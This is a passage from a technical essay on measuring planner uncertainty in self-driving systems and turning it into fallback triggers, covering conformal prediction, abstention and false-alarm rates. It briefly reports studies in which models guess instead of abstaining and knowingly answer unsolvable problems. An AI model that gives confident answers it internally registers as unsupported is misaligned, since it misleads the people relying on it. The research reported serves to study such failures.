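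Trajectories need no sorting, because engineers can measure the spread between them directly. *Look Where It Matters* (2026), on robot arms, samples *K* action sequences and averages their standard deviation over the first *h* steps and the *D* directions of movement:

$$U = \frac{1}{hD}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(A^{(k)}_{j,d}-\bar{A}_{j,d}\right)^2}$$

For a car, *A* could be the position along and across the road, which would make *U* a distance in meters. The samples share the slow processing of images and text and repeat only the last stage, so this costs much less than ten written plans. But a large spread does not always mean trouble. If half the trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, both groups may be safe. (Averaging them would not be, since the mean path leads into the obstacle.)

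The spread between samples often grows further into the future. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) summarizes a robot method that follows a planned sequence only up to the point where the entropy between samples rises most sharply, then replans. A driving planner could use the same idea to decide how many seconds of a trajectory to trust.

### Why a score over words may say little about meters

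A planner can be sure which maneuver to make but wrong about where to make it. If all ten plans for the junction are to yield, their semantic entropy is zero, even though one trajectory may stop at the line and another two meters beyond it, in front of the van.

Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, measured how large such differences can be. They took NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and had it generate 16 trajectories for each of 498 recorded moments of driving. For each trajectory they computed the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the planned waypoints and those that the recorded car actually followed:

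$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \hat{p}_h - p_h \rVert$$

With one camera, the error averaged 3.76 meters over all trajectories, but only 1.67 meters for the best of the 16 generated for each scene. With four cameras, the figures were 1.98 and 0.68 meters. All 16 trajectories for a scene came from the same language output, so a score computed from the words would have been the same for all of them and could not have distinguished the best from the worst. It might still separate easy scenes from hard ones.

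Displacement error counts a safe path as wrong if the recorded driver took a different one. But a designer who wants to know whether the car will stop before the line still needs a score that depends on the trajectory.

Zhang and colleagues found that the internal state of the Alpamayo planner helps predict which of its trajectories will be more accurate. Alpamayo refines each trajectory from random noise in ten steps. A simple linear formula applied to the network's internal state after the first step chose trajectories with an average error of 3.09 meters in the one-camera setting, 18% lower than choosing at random. It ranked 65% of candidate pairs correctly. The method runs the first step on all 16 candidates but finishes only the chosen one, so it needs 25 evaluations of the network instead of 160. However, it only compares candidates for the same scene. If all 16 are bad, it picks the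 least bad one without indicating a problem, so it cannot serve by itself as the trigger for a fallback maneuver.

*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) comes closer to providing a trigger for a fallback maneuver. It measures how strongly a planned trajectory depends on each camera view and uses the pattern to predict displacement error. The method was tested on three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. In scenes not used to fit the method, the best single measure for each planner identified the worst tenth of plans with an AUROC of 72% to 76%. These planners go from sensor data to trajectories without a language model, so the result may not carry over to a VLA.

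### Disagreement between velocity fields

Alpamayo and many robot VLAs produce motion by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers, and a network computes a "velocity", which here means the direction and rate at which to change those numbers, not the car's speed. Several small steps turn the numbers into a trajectory. The network's velocities at all possible points form its velocity field.

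Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train two or more copies of a model on the same data in different orders and compare their velocities at the same points. With *M* copies and *N* steps, the score is

$$u = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}\;\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\left\lVert v_i\!\left(x^{(i)}_\ell\right) - v_j\!\left(x^{(i)}_\ell\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

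Here *x* is the half-finished trajectory that copy *i* has reached at step *ℓ*, *v* is the velocity, and *s* runs from 0 for pure noise toward 1 for the finished trajectory. The fraction gives more weight to disagreement late in the process, and 𝔼 is an average over random starting points. Römer and colleagues derive the formula from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and show that the average divergence between copies is an approximate upper limit on epistemic uncertainty.

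The score therefore reflects gaps in what the model has learned and is largely unaffected by ambiguity in the scene. Suppose both copies have learned from many examples that a certain gesture by a police officer means "go" 55% of the time and "wait" 45% of the time. Their velocity fields agree, so the score is low, although sampled trajectories would split almost evenly. An unfamiliar vehicle could have the opposite effect. If each copy strongly favored a different response, the score would be high, although samples from either copy would mostly agree with each other. A car that used only this score would miss the ambiguity of the gesture, and one that used only samples from a single copy might miss the model's uncertainty about the vehicle.

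Römer and colleagues compared each score with how often the robot succeeded on a set of long simulated tasks for robot arms. For SmolVLA, a small robot model, the rank correlation was 0.71 for velocity-field disagreement, where 1 means the score orders the tasks perfectly. It was 0.31 for the entropy of sampled actions. For two scores over the model's language tokens, entropy and perplexity, it was 0.10 and −0.04, which is close to no relationship. This supports the suspicion that scores over words carry little information about motion, though the evidence comes from one small model that moves objects with an arm.

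They also used the score to detect failures during a run, setting the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that here needed only successful runs. Averaged over two simulations and a real arm, balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for the next best method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs with no false alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The monitor raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, which implies that it detected about 63% of failures. Under a stricter measure that gives more credit for early alarms, the figure was 60%. Early alarms matter more for a car than for an arm, which can usually stop without putting anyone in danger.

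The extra computing time depends on how many copies run and how thoroughly the monitor compares them. The delays and accuracies below come from the real arm, and the last column converts each delay into distance for a car at 120 km/h:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Added delay | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 78% | 251 ms | 8.4 m |
| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms | 3.0 m |
| Two copies, compared at one step from one random start | 70% | 32 ms | 1.1 m |
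| One model and a version with slightly altered weights, compared in the same way | 68% | 29 ms | 1.0 m |

These delays would be tolerable in many driving situations. Memory could be a bigger problem, because the largest Alpamayo model already needs more memory than the in-car computer has, and a second full copy would make the shortage worse.

Several groups are trying to avoid the extra copies. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to a trained model's weights and measures how much its actions change. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates how much the velocities would vary across all the weights that fit the training data reasonably well. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) uses a single pass to measure the curvature of the path from noise to action, which is nearly straight when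 the right action is clear. All this work is on robots. Alpamayo also uses flow matching, so engineers could compute these scores for it, but they cannot infer from robot results how many driving errors the scores would catch.

### Results on driving questions

In October 2026, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues tested an uncertainty score called VAUQ on five models, including Alpamayo 1.5 (*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). VAUQ combines the entropy of the answer with a measure of how much the answer depends on the relevant parts of the image. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, its AUROC was between 49% and 57%, hardly better than chance. On 1,117 questions about objects around a car, it was between 52% and 67%.

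They also measured calibration error. This involves sorting answers into bins by the model's confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin *b* weighted by its number of answers *n_b* out of *N*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\rvert$$

On the theory questions, DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving, had the lowest calibration error of the five, at 13.5 percentage points, but its AUROC was 49%. On the object questions, Qwen3.5 had the highest AUROC, 67%, with a calibration error of 49.5 points. Qwen3.5's score would be more useful to a designer, because engineers can often correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores against past results. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot help when they don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

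Artificial glare lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on the object questions from 42% to 30%. The AUROC on these questions fell for four of the five models, in one case from 65% to 52%, and rose for Alpamayo from 52% to 55%. Low sun is a common cause of poor camera images, and for most of these models it would also make the warning less reliable.

Mammen and colleagues tested answers to questions, even for Alpamayo, whose main output is a trajectory. Their results are evidence against a design in which a VLM advises the planner in words, but they provide much less evidence about whether a score could detect a bad trajectory.

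### Guessing and abstaining

With any of these scores, the surrounding software decides when to disregard the model. A model can also abstain by answering that it cannot tell. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and grading discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one, a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If each wrong answer lost four points, guessing would raise the average score only above 80% confidence. They recommend changing how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

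Displacement error gives a trajectory planner even less incentive to abstain. It assigns a distance to every trajectory but has no score for declining to output one, so a planner trained and selected by this measure learns to output its best guess in every scene.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 text datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still give one. Both papers tested models only on text. If the second finding also holds for planners, engineers may learn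 more from a planner's internal state than from the text it writes.

The most direct evidence for driving comes from DriveAnswer, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026). The model gets each question twice, first with all the images it needs and then without something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving. The correct response the second time is to abstain. The main test has 2,830 such pairs.

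Five open models answered without enough evidence in 30% (Gemma 4) to 71% (LLaVA-OneVision) of cases. The questions came in pairs, one with enough evidence and one without, and even Gemma answered the first correctly and abstained on the second in only 44% of pairs. Qwen3-VL answered 83% of the questions about motion correctly when it had enough images, but got both halves right in only 1% of those pairs. It could usually locate the road user in question, so its problem was failing to recognize when the images did not show enough. The models also abstained in 7% to 17% of cases where they had enough evidence.

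*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found a similar weakness on spatial questions, some about partly or wholly hidden objects. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were justified) and recall (the share of cases calling for abstention in which it abstained).

Training can quickly reduce unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma and Qwen on examples with full evidence and with missing evidence, where "abstain" was the right answer whenever evidence was missing. Unsupported answers fell from 30% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 51% to 1.7% for Qwen. Accuracy with full evidence also rose, to 82% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen, so the models had not simply learned to abstain more often. The test scenes were new to the models, but the question types and the ways of withholding evidence were the same as in training. An officer's gesture can be ambiguous even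 when every camera shows it clearly and no frame is missing, which makes it a different problem.

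## Deciding how much uncertainty should trigger a fallback

An uncertainty score affects how the car drives only once engineers add a trigger, a rule that uses the score to decide when to switch to a fallback maneuver. The simplest trigger is a threshold. If it is too high, the car follows bad plans, and if it is too low, the car slows or stops unnecessarily. Where to set it depends on how serious each mistake is.

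### The cost threshold

Suppose that continuing has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and that a fallback maneuver would avoid this loss at a cost *F*. Continuing costs *pL* on average and the fallback costs *F* every time, so the car should switch when

$$pL > F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{L}$$

*F* includes the delay and any danger that the maneuver creates, such as another driver hitting the stopped car. The harm figures below are invented, and one unit is as bad as a one-minute delay.

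| Where the car would stop | Cost of stopping, *F* | Loss from a collision, *L* | Threshold, *F/L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane on a quiet street | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| In a motorway lane | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| On a motorway's hard shoulder | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

A 1% risk of collision justifies stopping on the quiet street but not in the motorway lane. A collision on the motorway is ten times as bad as one on the quiet street, but stopping in the motorway lane is 250 times as bad as stopping on the street. If the car can easily reach a hard shoulder, the same 1% risk justifies stopping there.

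Slowing down changes the calculation again. Suppose that dropping to 90 km/h in the motorway lane costs 100 units and avoids half of the expected loss. It is then better than continuing once *p* exceeds 100/50,000, or 0.2%. An in-lane stop now has to be better than slowing, not just better than continuing, and this requires a risk above 9.8%. Between 0.2% and 9.8%, the car should slow down and keep driving. (Where the law requires a stop, it overrides this result.)

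The probability *p* is hard to estimate. It is the probability of a loss, not of a wrong plan, and most wrong plans do no harm. If a planner is wrong at 40% of doubtful junctions and one wrong choice in 1,000 causes a collision, *p* is 0.04%, which is below every threshold in the table. Engineers can estimate the error rate for each range of scores from past results, but they rarely have data on enough collisions to estimate well how often a wrong choice causes one.

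### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction avoids part of this problem because it sets a threshold from past results and doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Suppose a planner must choose between "yield", "go" and "stop" at junctions, and its engineers will accept an error rate *α* of 10%.

1. **Calibration set.** The engineers collect *n* junctions that the model did not see in training and label each with the correct choice. Here *n* is 99.
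2. **Scores.** For each junction they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. **Quantile.** They sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here this is the 90th smallest of the 99. Suppose it is 0.72.
4. **Prediction set.** At a new junction, the car keeps every option whose score would be 0.72 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 28%.

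When planning the left turn across the van's path, the planner assigned 60% to yielding, 30% to going and 10% to stopping. Its prediction set therefore contained "yield" and "go", which require different motions, so the trigger fired. If the planner had assigned 90% to yielding, the set would have contained only "yield" and the car would have continued with its plan.

The method works because, if the new junction comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option. This probability is called coverage. The 90% minimum holds even for a poor model, although its sets are larger.

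A planner whose sets of options have 90% coverage can still be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts on a single option. Suppose it faces 1,000 junctions and its sets contain the correct option at 900, so coverage is 90%. If the set has a single option at 500 junctions, and all 100 misses are among these, the car is wrong 20% of the time when it acts on a single option.

Strict targets also need a lot of data. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration scenes. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the threshold becomes infinite and every option stays in the set. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses 300 independent drive sessions from three cities, with targets of 90% and 95%. Even if all 300 were used for calibration, the lowest error rate they could support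 would be about 0.3%.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, the best-known use of this method with a language-model planner. KnowNo turns a robot's choice of next step into a multiple-choice question. A language model proposes four steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as the scores. Scoring letters avoids the penalty on long plans. If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person and asks for help.

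Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenarios. An unlucky calibration set can give a threshold that is too lenient, so they tightened it until the target success rate would hold for 99% of calibration sets. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. However, it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

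A less suitable model still met its target by getting help more often. In a set of kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 favored certain answer letters regardless of the question. With KnowNo, it still planned correctly 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

A moving car cannot use KnowNo in the same way. The robot's guarantee of success depends on a person who always picks the right option, and the robot can wait for the answer. If a car brakes when its set of options contains both "yield" and "go", the right choice is still unknown. KnowNo can then limit only how often the car acts on a single wrong option, as a share of all its decisions. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, so it does not cover a pedestrian the cameras missed.

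*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a VLM that checks a robot's proposed actions, and distinguishes an unclear instruction, which a question can resolve, from a task that the robot's control software cannot perform. A car needs a similar distinction, since looking again may clarify a gesture but will not fix a gap in the model's training. *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed error rate with a policy that learns how cautious to be in each case. This is closer to the cost threshold, under which a quiet street and a motorway should have different uncertainty limits.

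### When average coverage hides the dangerous scenes

Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose a VLM answers 1,000 questions about road scenes, 950 routine and 50 high-risk. Its prediction sets contain the right answer for 880 of the routine questions and 20 of the high-risk ones. Average coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but coverage in the high-risk scenes is 40%.

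*Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA* (ICML 2026) reports that the standard method can fall far short on rare perception questions and in high-risk scenes. Its remedy uses the uncertainty of the car's planner and the stability of the planned trajectory over time. A trajectory that keeps changing suggests a difficult scene, even if the VLM is confident. The most effective version computes the threshold from the calibration examples most similar to the current scene, giving the closest ones the most weight.

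The test used 16,655 question-and-answer pairs from WaymoQA and six VLMs. Coverage improved for all six in the band of VLM uncertainty where it had been worst. Average coverage of the worst-covered groups also rose, and the prediction sets grew only modestly. This is good evidence that a planner's behavior contains information about difficulty that the VLM's own probabilities lack. But the test only measured answers to questions, so it does not show how often a trigger built on these sets would stop a car correctly.

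Another approach is to calibrate separately for each kind of risk, as *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) does for categories such as hidden road users and interactions between vehicles. Without further assumptions, no method can use finite data to guarantee coverage for every individual scene, so engineers have to choose which groups of scenes the guarantee should apply to.

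A trigger's performance on unsafe plans matters most. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed a VLM a camera image with the planned trajectory drawn on it and asked whether the plan was safe. They defined an unsafe plan as one that would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds, and aimed to miss at most 10% of these. The results below are for the model Qwen on 15,321 simulated frames from scenarios they had not used for calibration.

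| Version | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Thresholds adapted to the scene, with one correction for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Separate thresholds for safe and unsafe plans, not adapted to the scene | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Separate thresholds, adapted to the scene | 89.6% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a nearly useless monitor into one that catches most unsafe plans, but the calibrated monitor also flags half of the safe ones. Roughly three-quarters of its alarms were false, even though the scenarios were deliberately difficult and about one plan in six was unsafe. In ordinary driving, unsafe plans are much rarer, so nearly all alarms would be false. Calibrating to a target for missed dangers does not limit false alarms. Engineers can limit them by calibrating only on safe runs instead, but then they have no bound on how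 many dangers the monitor misses.

### Unfamiliar scenes and chains of decisions

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration scenes and the new scene would make no statistical difference. If engineers calibrate the junction planner in dry weather and it then snows, the model may give the correct choice much lower probabilities. More than 10% of scores will then exceed 0.72, and coverage will fall below 90%, but the threshold will stay the same and give no sign of the drop. The guarantee can fail in scenes that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training or calibration data, which is where a driver would most want it to hold.

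Thresholds can become much less reliable when conditions differ from those used to calibrate them. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues tested monitors on simulated robot arms, with thresholds set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On tasks held back from calibration, one type of monitor gave false alarms in 26.5%. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) finds that, with images, coverage of some classes of object can fail even while average coverage looks acceptable.

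A drive also consists of many decisions. If each had a 90% chance of being covered and they were independent, the chance of covering 20 in a row would be only 12%. Real decisions are not independent, because each affects what the car sees next. After one wrong turn, the car may face a series of scenes that it would never have met on the correct route, so a guarantee for single decisions implies little about the whole drive.

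KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole tasks, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct step of each. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that follow directions through buildings. Each route contributes only its worst confidence-adjusted score, however many steps it has. If new routes are exchangeable with the calibration routes, the set contains the correct action at every step on at least 90% of routes.

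Calibrating by route produces larger sets of actions, because one difficult step determines the score of a whole route. In buildings absent from training, ordinary calibration with a 90% target covered the correct action at 85% of steps for the agent DUET, with an average of 2.6 actions per set. Calibration by route covered 97% of steps, but with 6.7 actions per set. Even then, the share of routes covered from start to finish met its target in only one of the conditions with new buildings.

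Feliren and colleagues also let DUET request the correct action whenever its set was too large. Its success rate rose from 71% without help to 91% when it requested help at about a third of steps. The help came from a simulator that always gave the correct action, and it changed the rest of the route, so the original guarantee no longer applied. A successful fallback maneuver causes the same problem, because a car that has slowed down and dropped behind a truck encounters different scenes from the ones its engineers used for calibration.

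### False alarms per hour

A small error rate per decision can produce many unnecessary fallbacks. A planner that makes two decisions a second makes 7,200 an hour. If 0.1% of these trigger a fallback without good reason, and the errors are independent, the car has about seven unnecessary fallbacks an hour. To have only one in 100 hours, it needs an error rate of one in 720,000 decisions. A planner that makes ten decisions a second would need one-fifth of that rate.

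Whether one in 100 hours is good enough depends again on the costs. If a share *q* of decisions would lead to a loss and the trigger catches a fraction *d* of them, the trigger is worth having only while its false-alarm rate *f* satisfies

$$f < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{d\,(L-F)}{F}$$

Suppose that one decision in 100 million would lead to the motorway collision and the trigger catches every one. At the invented costs above, stopping in the lane is worthwhile only if false stops occur less than once every 730 hours or so. Slowing to 90 km/h avoids only half the loss, but it costs so much less that it is still worthwhile with a false alarm every 28 hours.

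Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made a more detailed calculation of this kind for robot arms that stop and restart a task. Between 11% and 14% of runs failed, but even for a detector that caught every failure at the start, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. A real monitor detected failures later, which lowered its limit to 1.0% in one setting, and its actual rate was 7.3%. All the failures were time-outs, so missing one only wasted time. A missed collision does far more harm, which raises the acceptable rate, but dangerous plans are also much rarer on the road than failures were in these tests, which lowers it.

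The figure of seven false triggers an hour assumes independent errors, but successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a confusing shadow may set off six alarms in three seconds. Passengers would experience these as one alarm, so Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, counted each unbroken run of alarms as a single event. They tested their collision monitor with four planners on recorded city driving. It detected only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan would have led to a collision when they allowed one false event every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when they allowed one every 30 seconds.

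One false event every two minutes is 3,000 times the rate of one every 100 hours. Xiong and colleagues point out that their test data, with only 50 minutes of driving, was too short to measure a rate of even one an hour. The published monitors therefore raise false alarms far too often for a passenger to tolerate a full stop each time, so the surrounding software would have to filter the alarms or respond to them more gently.

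### Persistence, exit thresholds and graded responses

A persistence rule makes the car wait until several decisions in a row exceed the threshold. With two decisions a second and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, independent errors would give these results:

| Flags needed in a row | False triggers | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 an hour | None | 0 m | 0 m |
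| Two | One in 139 hours | 0.5 s | 7 m | 17 m |
| Three | One in 139,000 hours | 1.0 s | 14 m | 33 m |

Requiring two flags in a row works well against random flicker in the scores but poorly against a shadow that stays in view. The rule would meet the target of one false trigger in 100 hours if false flags were independent. But if each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the seven false flags an hour fall into about 3.6 runs, half of which last at least two decisions. The car would then have a false trigger almost twice an hour.

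Waiting for repeated flags also discards real warnings. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this approach on a monitor that checks whether the trajectories from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 match the model's written reasoning. The planner produces ten plans a second, so each extra flag adds only a tenth of a second of delay. Requiring two flags in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of real mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Requiring three lowered it to 44%. Voting rules, such as three flags out of five, did worse than a single flag on both measures. These figures come from 92 recorded cases. The monitor needed about 30 seconds for each verdict, so it could not yet run in a moving car.

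Engineers can also add up evidence instead of counting flags, so that one very high score counts for more than two marginal ones. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this while limiting the probability of a false alarm over a whole run, and varies the threshold over time to balance unnecessary alarms against slow detection. *ReAP* (2026), on robots, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also vary the threshold during a run, because a score that is normal at one stage may be a warning at another. A car's scores, for example, might regularly rise as it approaches a junction. A robot's task has a beginning and an end, but for a car, engineers would have to decide what counts as one run.

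If a car slows whenever its estimated risk exceeds 0.2% and speeds up whenever the risk drops below that, a risk that hovers around 0.2% will make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. Separate entry and exit thresholds solve this problem. For example, engineers could require the risk to stay below 0.1% for three seconds before the car resumes its speed. This delays the return to normal driving but not the fallback. In three more seconds at 90 km/h instead of 120, the car travels 25 meters less.

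The strictest exit rule is never to resume. Xiong and colleagues tested this rule in a simulator, where the car braked to a standstill at the first alarm and stayed there. Collisions fell from 64% of runs to 24%. But every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would stop unnecessarily on an ordinary road.

Graded responses require stronger evidence for more disruptive maneuvers. At the strictest setting in Yu and colleagues' tests, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, but they caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches, which suits a disruptive fallback. The loosest setting caught at least 88% of mismatches, but most of its alarms were false, and Yu and colleagues recommend it only for minor responses such as logging the plan for review. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that replacing a full reset with a short recovery movement cut the excess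 penalty from the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. But in their main tests, they found no clear evidence that any monitor was better than never intervening, even with the milder response.

Grading the response can also recover much of the distance lost while waiting for repeated flags. For example, a car travelling at 120 km/h might need three flags over one second before it brakes to a stop at 3 m/s². If it keeps its speed during that second, it stops 219 meters after the first flag, compared with 185 meters if it had braked at once. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² while it waits, it stops after 196 meters. If the later flags do not come, the false alarm has slowed the car by 7 km/h.

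## Catching errors the model is confident about

Counting flags or adding up evidence helps only if the uncertainty score rises. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h toward roadworks with a concrete barrier across the lane. The car's VLM classifies the lane as clear with 97% confidence, and the planner keeps the car at the same speed.

Suppose also that the VLM has given this report, with this confidence, at 1,000 sites. The lane was clear at 970 of them and blocked at 30, so the VLM's 97% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A 95% threshold lets the car drive on at every site, including the 30 blocked ones, while a 98% threshold stops it at every site, including the 970 clear ones. No threshold can separate the blocked sites from the clear ones, because all 1,000 reports have the same score. Repeated sampling can't separate them either if the VLM always answers "clear". The car needs something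 other than the VLM's confidence to detect the barrier.

*OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han et al., 2026) attributes such errors partly to how general VLMs process images. These models learn mostly from 2D images and do not represent each road user as a separate object with a position, which makes them prone to confident but wrong descriptions. The OpenDriveVLA system therefore detects and tracks objects in 3D before passing them to its language model. This should reduce invented or missed objects, but the language model can still give too little weight to an object it receives.

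*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector to illustrate that errors also occur inside the ODD. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The detector may also have failed to learn some other sign because its training settings favored the best overall score. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar scenes, such as the embedding-based anomaly detector in AESOP, might flag a Chinese sign or a rare one. It has little evidence of an error when the scene looks ordinary but the model hasn't learned the sign.

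### How much driving models use the picture

A driving model can also rely too little on its camera. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the image from the input to Impromptu-VLA, an open model that normally receives one front-camera image and text describing the car's own state and its motion over the past three seconds. On recorded drives, removing the image raised the model's average displacement error over the next three seconds by only 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 meters. Recent motion predicts the near future well because cars usually carry on as before. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a planner called Ego-MLP that uses only the car's own motion had an average error of 0.78 meters, against 2.11 meters for ST-P3, which uses cameras.

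Carrying on as before is the wrong response to a barrier, so He and colleagues also tested Impromptu-VLA in a simulator that stages dangerous encounters and in which the model's driving affects what happens next. Removing the image lowered the safety score by 15% and raised the collision rate from 77% to 79%. The small rise is not reassuring, since the model already crashed in most runs with the image. In one scenario with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down when it had the image but drove on without it.

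The model performed worse with a poor image than with no image. When He and colleagues cut the image resolution by 90%, the safety score fell by 32% and the collision rate reached 85%. Displacement error on the recorded drives rose by less than 3%, so engineers using only that measure would have seen almost nothing wrong. These results come from one small model with a single camera, and other VLAs may use their images better.

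The damage from a bad image also depends on what the car is doing. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, the first Alpamayo model, on 1,996 recorded clips. They disturbed each clip's images in eight ways, using noise, fog, darkening and brightening. For each maneuver, they found the strongest noise at which the average displacement error stayed within 15% of its value for clean images. They also sorted the cases where a disturbance changed the model's written explanation into six bands by how far the trajectory moved, and counted the share in the top two.

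| Maneuver | Clips | Strongest noise tolerated (70 was the maximum tested) | Share of large deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging to the right | 7 | 30 | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Responding to a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |

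The model tolerated more noise at junctions than in lane keeping, because traffic lights and crossing traffic stand out even in a noisy image. Lane-keeping errors were mostly small drifts, but an error at a junction can turn "stop" into "go" and change the whole trajectory. An engineer who looked only at noise tolerance might relax the monitor at junctions, where errors move the car furthest.

The differences in tolerance are less certain than they appear in the table. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both of NVIDIA, resampled their clips, the limit reached 70 in only 56% of resamples for stop signals and 58% for intersections. The figures for nudging come from seven clips. The study measured how far trajectories moved and had no data on crashes, so a large deviation does not necessarily mean a collision.

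### Checks that ignore the model's confidence

A geometric check places a rectangle representing the car's outline at each waypoint of the trajectory and tests whether it overlaps anything solid or leaves the road. The check can also test whether the path requires sharper turning or harder braking than the tires allow. In the roadworks example, the rectangle overlaps the barrier, so the check rejects the trajectory regardless of the VLM's confidence.

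The tests for turning and braking would not have caught this error, because a car can physically follow a straight path at constant speed whether or not a barrier blocks it. Alpamayo, for instance, builds its trajectories from accelerations and curvatures, which according to NVIDIA makes them physically feasible by design, but that does not ensure the path is clear.

Conventional software can also check a learned planner's maneuvers against traffic rules written into it. The technology writer Ksenia Se rode in a Mercedes-Benz with NVIDIA's driving software and interviewed Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business. She gives the example of a junction where turning right on red is illegal. A learned planner might find a gap in the traffic and start to turn, and the conventional software blocks the turn. That software still has to detect the sign, so this test can fail because of bad perception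 too.

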